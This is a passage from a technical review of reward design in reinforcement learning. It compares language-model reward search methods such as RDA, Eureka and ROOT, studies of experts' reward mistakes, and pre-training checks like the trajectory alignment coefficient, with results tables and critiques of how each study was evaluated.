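They write that they divided the ratings by 5, but then no score could be as low as 0.08, because the lowest rating, 1, would give 0.2. The scores make sense if a rating of 1 counts as 0 and a rating of 5 counts as 1. On that scale, the final package score of 0.68 is a rating of about 3.7, between "partially correct" and "mostly correct".

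The tests covered 12 tasks with a robot arm at a table and four with a humanoid:

| Reward | Arm: alignment | Arm: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the arm tasks, a reward for success alone scored 0.28 on alignment and 0.17 on success.

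Eureka came close to RDA on the arm tasks, where the instructions mostly describe an end state, such as a charger plugged into a socket. A success measure covers nearly all of such an instruction. The charger task was the only one that RDA solved and the other methods didn't. An early policy held the charger in front of the socket without pushing it in. GPT-5 detected that the reward levelled off there and added a term that rises steeply over the last centimetre.

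The humanoid instructions also specify how to do the task, and RDA's alignment was much higher than Eureka's on these tasks. The benchmark came without written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, and the human-written rewards were graded partly on requirements their designers had never seen. RDA also failed in more than half of its attempts on these tasks. In a basketball task, for example, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it.

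### What the video analysis contributed

Lee and colleagues then added RDA's components to Eureka one at a time, on the charger and package tasks:

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Also continues training from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Also analyses videos | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Also uses subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Video analysis made by far the largest difference. The evidence that subtasks help is weaker. The numbers appear to be averages over six training runs across both tasks, so one more successful run could account for the rise in success from 0.83 to 1.00.

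RDA uses the videos both to choose the best reward and to revise it, and the experiment doesn't separate these two uses. It also doesn't compare RDA with Eureka using a better success measure. The simulator records the hands' positions, which RDA's own reward uses, so an engineer could require both hands to stay near the box for an attempt to count as successful. If the robot then learned to push properly with Eureka, the videos would mainly be useful for showing what the original measure had left out.

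RDA also did better with more candidate rewards per round. It scored 0.46 on alignment and 0.20 on success with one candidate, 0.58 and 0.51 with two, and 0.84 and 1.00 with eight. A full search took 20 to 40 GPU hours for an arm task and 240 to 360 for a humanoid task.

### Can a language model judge the videos?

Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to grade the results, to reduce the bias that might arise if GPT-5, which revised RDA's rewards, graded its own work. But OpenAI made both models, and they may still miss the same things. The comparison also favours RDA because its search selected for a model's judgement of the videos, which is close to what the alignment score measures, while Eureka's search selected for success. The 60 ratings per task come from only three trained policies.

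*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how far to trust GPT-4.1's judgements. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of agents in a realistic racing game, and ten people who knew the game judged the same pairs. The people agreed with each other 79 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 agreed with them 74 per cent of the time when it had both video and numerical driving data, 71 per cent with the data alone and 63 per cent with video alone.

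RDA's alignment scores come from the same model, which again used only video. Races are harder to judge than a thrown package, so the 63 per cent doesn't apply directly to these scores. The large gap between RDA and Eureka on the package is probably real, but smaller differences in alignment need human confirmation.

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, compared video ratings with measurements from the simulator. Their system searches for rewards that produce a style of movement the user describes, such as a trot. A success measure based on forward speed could accept a four-legged robot that pulls itself along with its front legs and drags the back ones.

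ROOT stores every reward in a tree, with its policy, the observed behaviour and the reason for each change. One language-model role proposes a revision, another criticizes it, and a third selects which earlier reward to revise and how. Because the tree includes failed attempts, ROOT can return to a reward that partly worked if later revisions are worse. A video model describes each new policy's behaviour. When the search ends, ROOT picks the policy whose description best fits the request.

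On seven simulated tasks, ROOT's average video rating was 4.14 out of 5, against 3.56 for the best alternative. People preferred its results in 51 to 63 per cent of comparisons, which suggests a modest improvement. The next table shows how far the video ratings could differ from scores computed from the simulator's variables:

| Behaviour | System | Video rating | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|---|
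| Trot | ROOT | 4.67 | 87% |
| Trot | Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 10% |
| Sideways crab-crawl | ROOT | 4.44 | 48% |
| Sideways crab-crawl | Text2Reward | 2.72 | 65% |

The two trots got almost the same video rating, although one scored nearly nine times as high in the simulator. The simulator score for trotting combines staying upright, following the commanded speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly. A robot could look like it is trotting and still miss the commanded speed. For the crab-crawl, the simulator score reflects foot contacts, and a robot can get these right while moving in a way that looks wrong. An engineer who checks only one of the two scores can therefore accept a policy that does badly on the other.

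### Searching with no success measure

In the main Gran Turismo experiment, the agent was meant to win races while obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. Sportsmanship is hard to put into a formula, so Ma and colleagues searched without a success measure. In each of four rounds, GPT-4o wrote ten rewards, a filter picked five, and the system trained an agent on each of the five. GPT-4.1 compared every pair of agents to find the best one. A person then watched that agent drive, and their comments went into the next prompt.

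Ma and colleagues used GT Sophy, an agent that can beat top human players and learned from an expert-designed reward, as their standard. A final agent was valid if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They ran each version of the search ten times:

| Search | Valid agents | Agents that finished higher than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, comments from a person | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
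| One reward per round, comments from a person | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

A person commented on only four agents per search, but replacing those comments with a language model's made more difference than reducing the number of rewards. Without the person's comments, the agents often exceeded the limits on contact and time off the track.

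Training took far more time than the comments did. A full run takes about ten days on one A100 graphics card and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each run in the search was a fifth as long, so training its 20 candidates one after another would take roughly 40 days of machine time.

### Mistakes that experts make

In the package task, the success measure was incomplete. Booth, Knox and colleagues found that people write bad rewards even with a complete measure, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, an hour to train an agent in a version of Singh and colleagues' grid with food and water. The measure was the number of steps the agent went without hunger. Participants chose the reward's four values, the learning algorithm and its settings, and could train as many agents as time allowed.

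Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each final reward. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83 per cent of the rewards led to the intended behaviour. Only 47 per cent did so in every layout, so the other 53 per cent of participants had submitted a reward that failed to describe the task. Each training run used one random layout, so a good score on an easy layout did not show whether the reward would work on a hard one.

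The usual mistake was to rate how good each state was without adding up the rewards over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for only hungry, −0.35 for only thirsty and −1 for both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay by the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of states seems sensible.

Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The agent becomes thirsty after about ten steps, so on a round trip it receives a reward of 0.3 for roughly nine steps, 1 for one step and −1 for nine steps, for a total of −5.3. An agent that stays by the water is hungry but usually not thirsty, so it averages a small positive reward per step.

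Participants also tended to fit their reward to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. Fifteen of them (68 per cent) had abandoned a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained agents on 5,196 rewards with discounts of 0.99 and 0.8. The two rankings of the rewards had a correlation of only 0.07. For 107 rewards trained with both the PPO and DDQN algorithms, the correlation between rankings was −0.04. A high score in a reward search is therefore evidence about how a reward works with a particular learner, and changing the learner may require a new search. However, these results come from a single small grid world.

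Published rewards have faults too. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight sanity checks, applied them to rewards from earlier self-driving research, and found flaws in nearly all of those rewards. According to Booth and colleagues, the researchers behind every publication in that survey reported designing their reward by trial and error.

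### Checking a reward before training on it

People can spot some faults in a reward by checking how it ranks behaviour they already understand. Suppose a driving reward gives a total of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes on 10 per cent of trips then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This is more than staying parked earns, although most people would rather leave the car parked. The reward favours driving for any crash rate below one in six.

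Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use this example to introduce the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person ranks some recorded attempts, and a program ranks them by their return under the proposed reward. If P pairs are in the same order in both rankings and Q pairs are in opposite orders, the coefficient is

(P − Q) / (P + Q)

when there are no ties. It is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. The driving example has four outcomes and so six pairs. The reward and the person disagree only about whether the risky driver is better than the parked car, which gives (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

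Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if all the attempts start from the same state and the last potential is zero in every recording that ends.

In one test, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two rewards for the food-and-water grid. They chose correctly 65 per cent of the time without the coefficient and 93 per cent with it. The expert ranking of 12 attempts that they received was generated from the success measure, so the study does not show whether the coefficient catches anything that the measure leaves out. A person would have to rank the attempts to test that.

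*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, in which eleven other practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander, using an expert's preferences between pairs of video clips. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts when participants had received the coefficient and 20 per cent when they had not. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, because the group without the coefficient had only five members, and its average and standard error are consistent with one person succeeding every time and the other four never succeeding. Even with the coefficient, participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average.

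The coefficient can only reveal faults that appear in the recorded attempts. If no attempt shows a robot throwing a package, a reward that favours throwing could still score 1. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend recording varied behaviour, for example from agents partly trained on different rewards.

The filter in the Gran Turismo study used the same coefficient, with GPT-4.1's preferences in place of a person's. Ma and colleagues found that the filter needed about 100 preferences to predict which rewards would train better agents. Each search collected 10 preferences per round over four rounds, so the filter probably contributed little.

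*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead tests candidate rewards with short training runs. It copies a partly trained policy, trains each copy briefly on a different reward and compares the copies on the success measure. With M test points during training, K rewards and L updates per trial, this takes M × K × L extra updates. For example, four test points, three rewards and 50 updates per trial would add 600 updates.

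The trials ranked the rewards unreliably when the policy was still weak, because none of the copies could do enough of the task for the rewards to make a difference. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, later trials favoured a different reward from the early ones. Wu and colleagues therefore trained first on a reward with frequent guidance and then switched to one closer to the real task. Final success rose from 2 to 16 per cent, but only to 9 per cent when the first stage was twice as long. These figures are averages over eight runs that varied widely, and the best schedule differed between sets of rewards. The trials use the same success measure as an ordinary search, so they would also count a thrown package as a success.

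### Which check catches which failure

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success measure | Looping, or waiting forever just short of the goal | Throwing the package | A full training run per reward |
| Success measure in many layouts | Rewards that work only in easy layouts | Anything the measure leaves out | More test episodes, and more training if each layout needs its own policy |
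| Adding up returns by hand | Drinking forever, or accepting too high a risk of a crash | Behaviour nobody thought of | An engineer's time, but no training |
| Trajectory alignment | A wrong ranking of recorded behaviour | Exploits that no recording shows | 12 ranked attempts in one study, about 100 preferences for the automatic filter |
| Short trial runs | Rewards that don't help the current policy | Anything the measure leaves out | M × K × L updates |
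| Video review by a model | Visible departures from the instruction | Wrong speeds, and contact that is hard to see | For RDA, 120 attempts to review per humanoid task, plus training |
| Comments from a person | Bad driving that a language model's comments failed to correct | Faults that don't occur while the person is watching | Four comments per search in the Gran Turismo study, plus training |

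Checks that need no training can come first, because every reward they reject saves a training run. Video review and comments from a person are most useful for finding requirements that nobody had written down. If the simulator records the relevant variables, an engineer can then add the requirement to the success measure. For the package, the measure could require that both hands stay near it during the push and that it is moving slowly when it arrives. Every later candidate would have to pass this test, and a thrown package would fail it without anyone watching the video.
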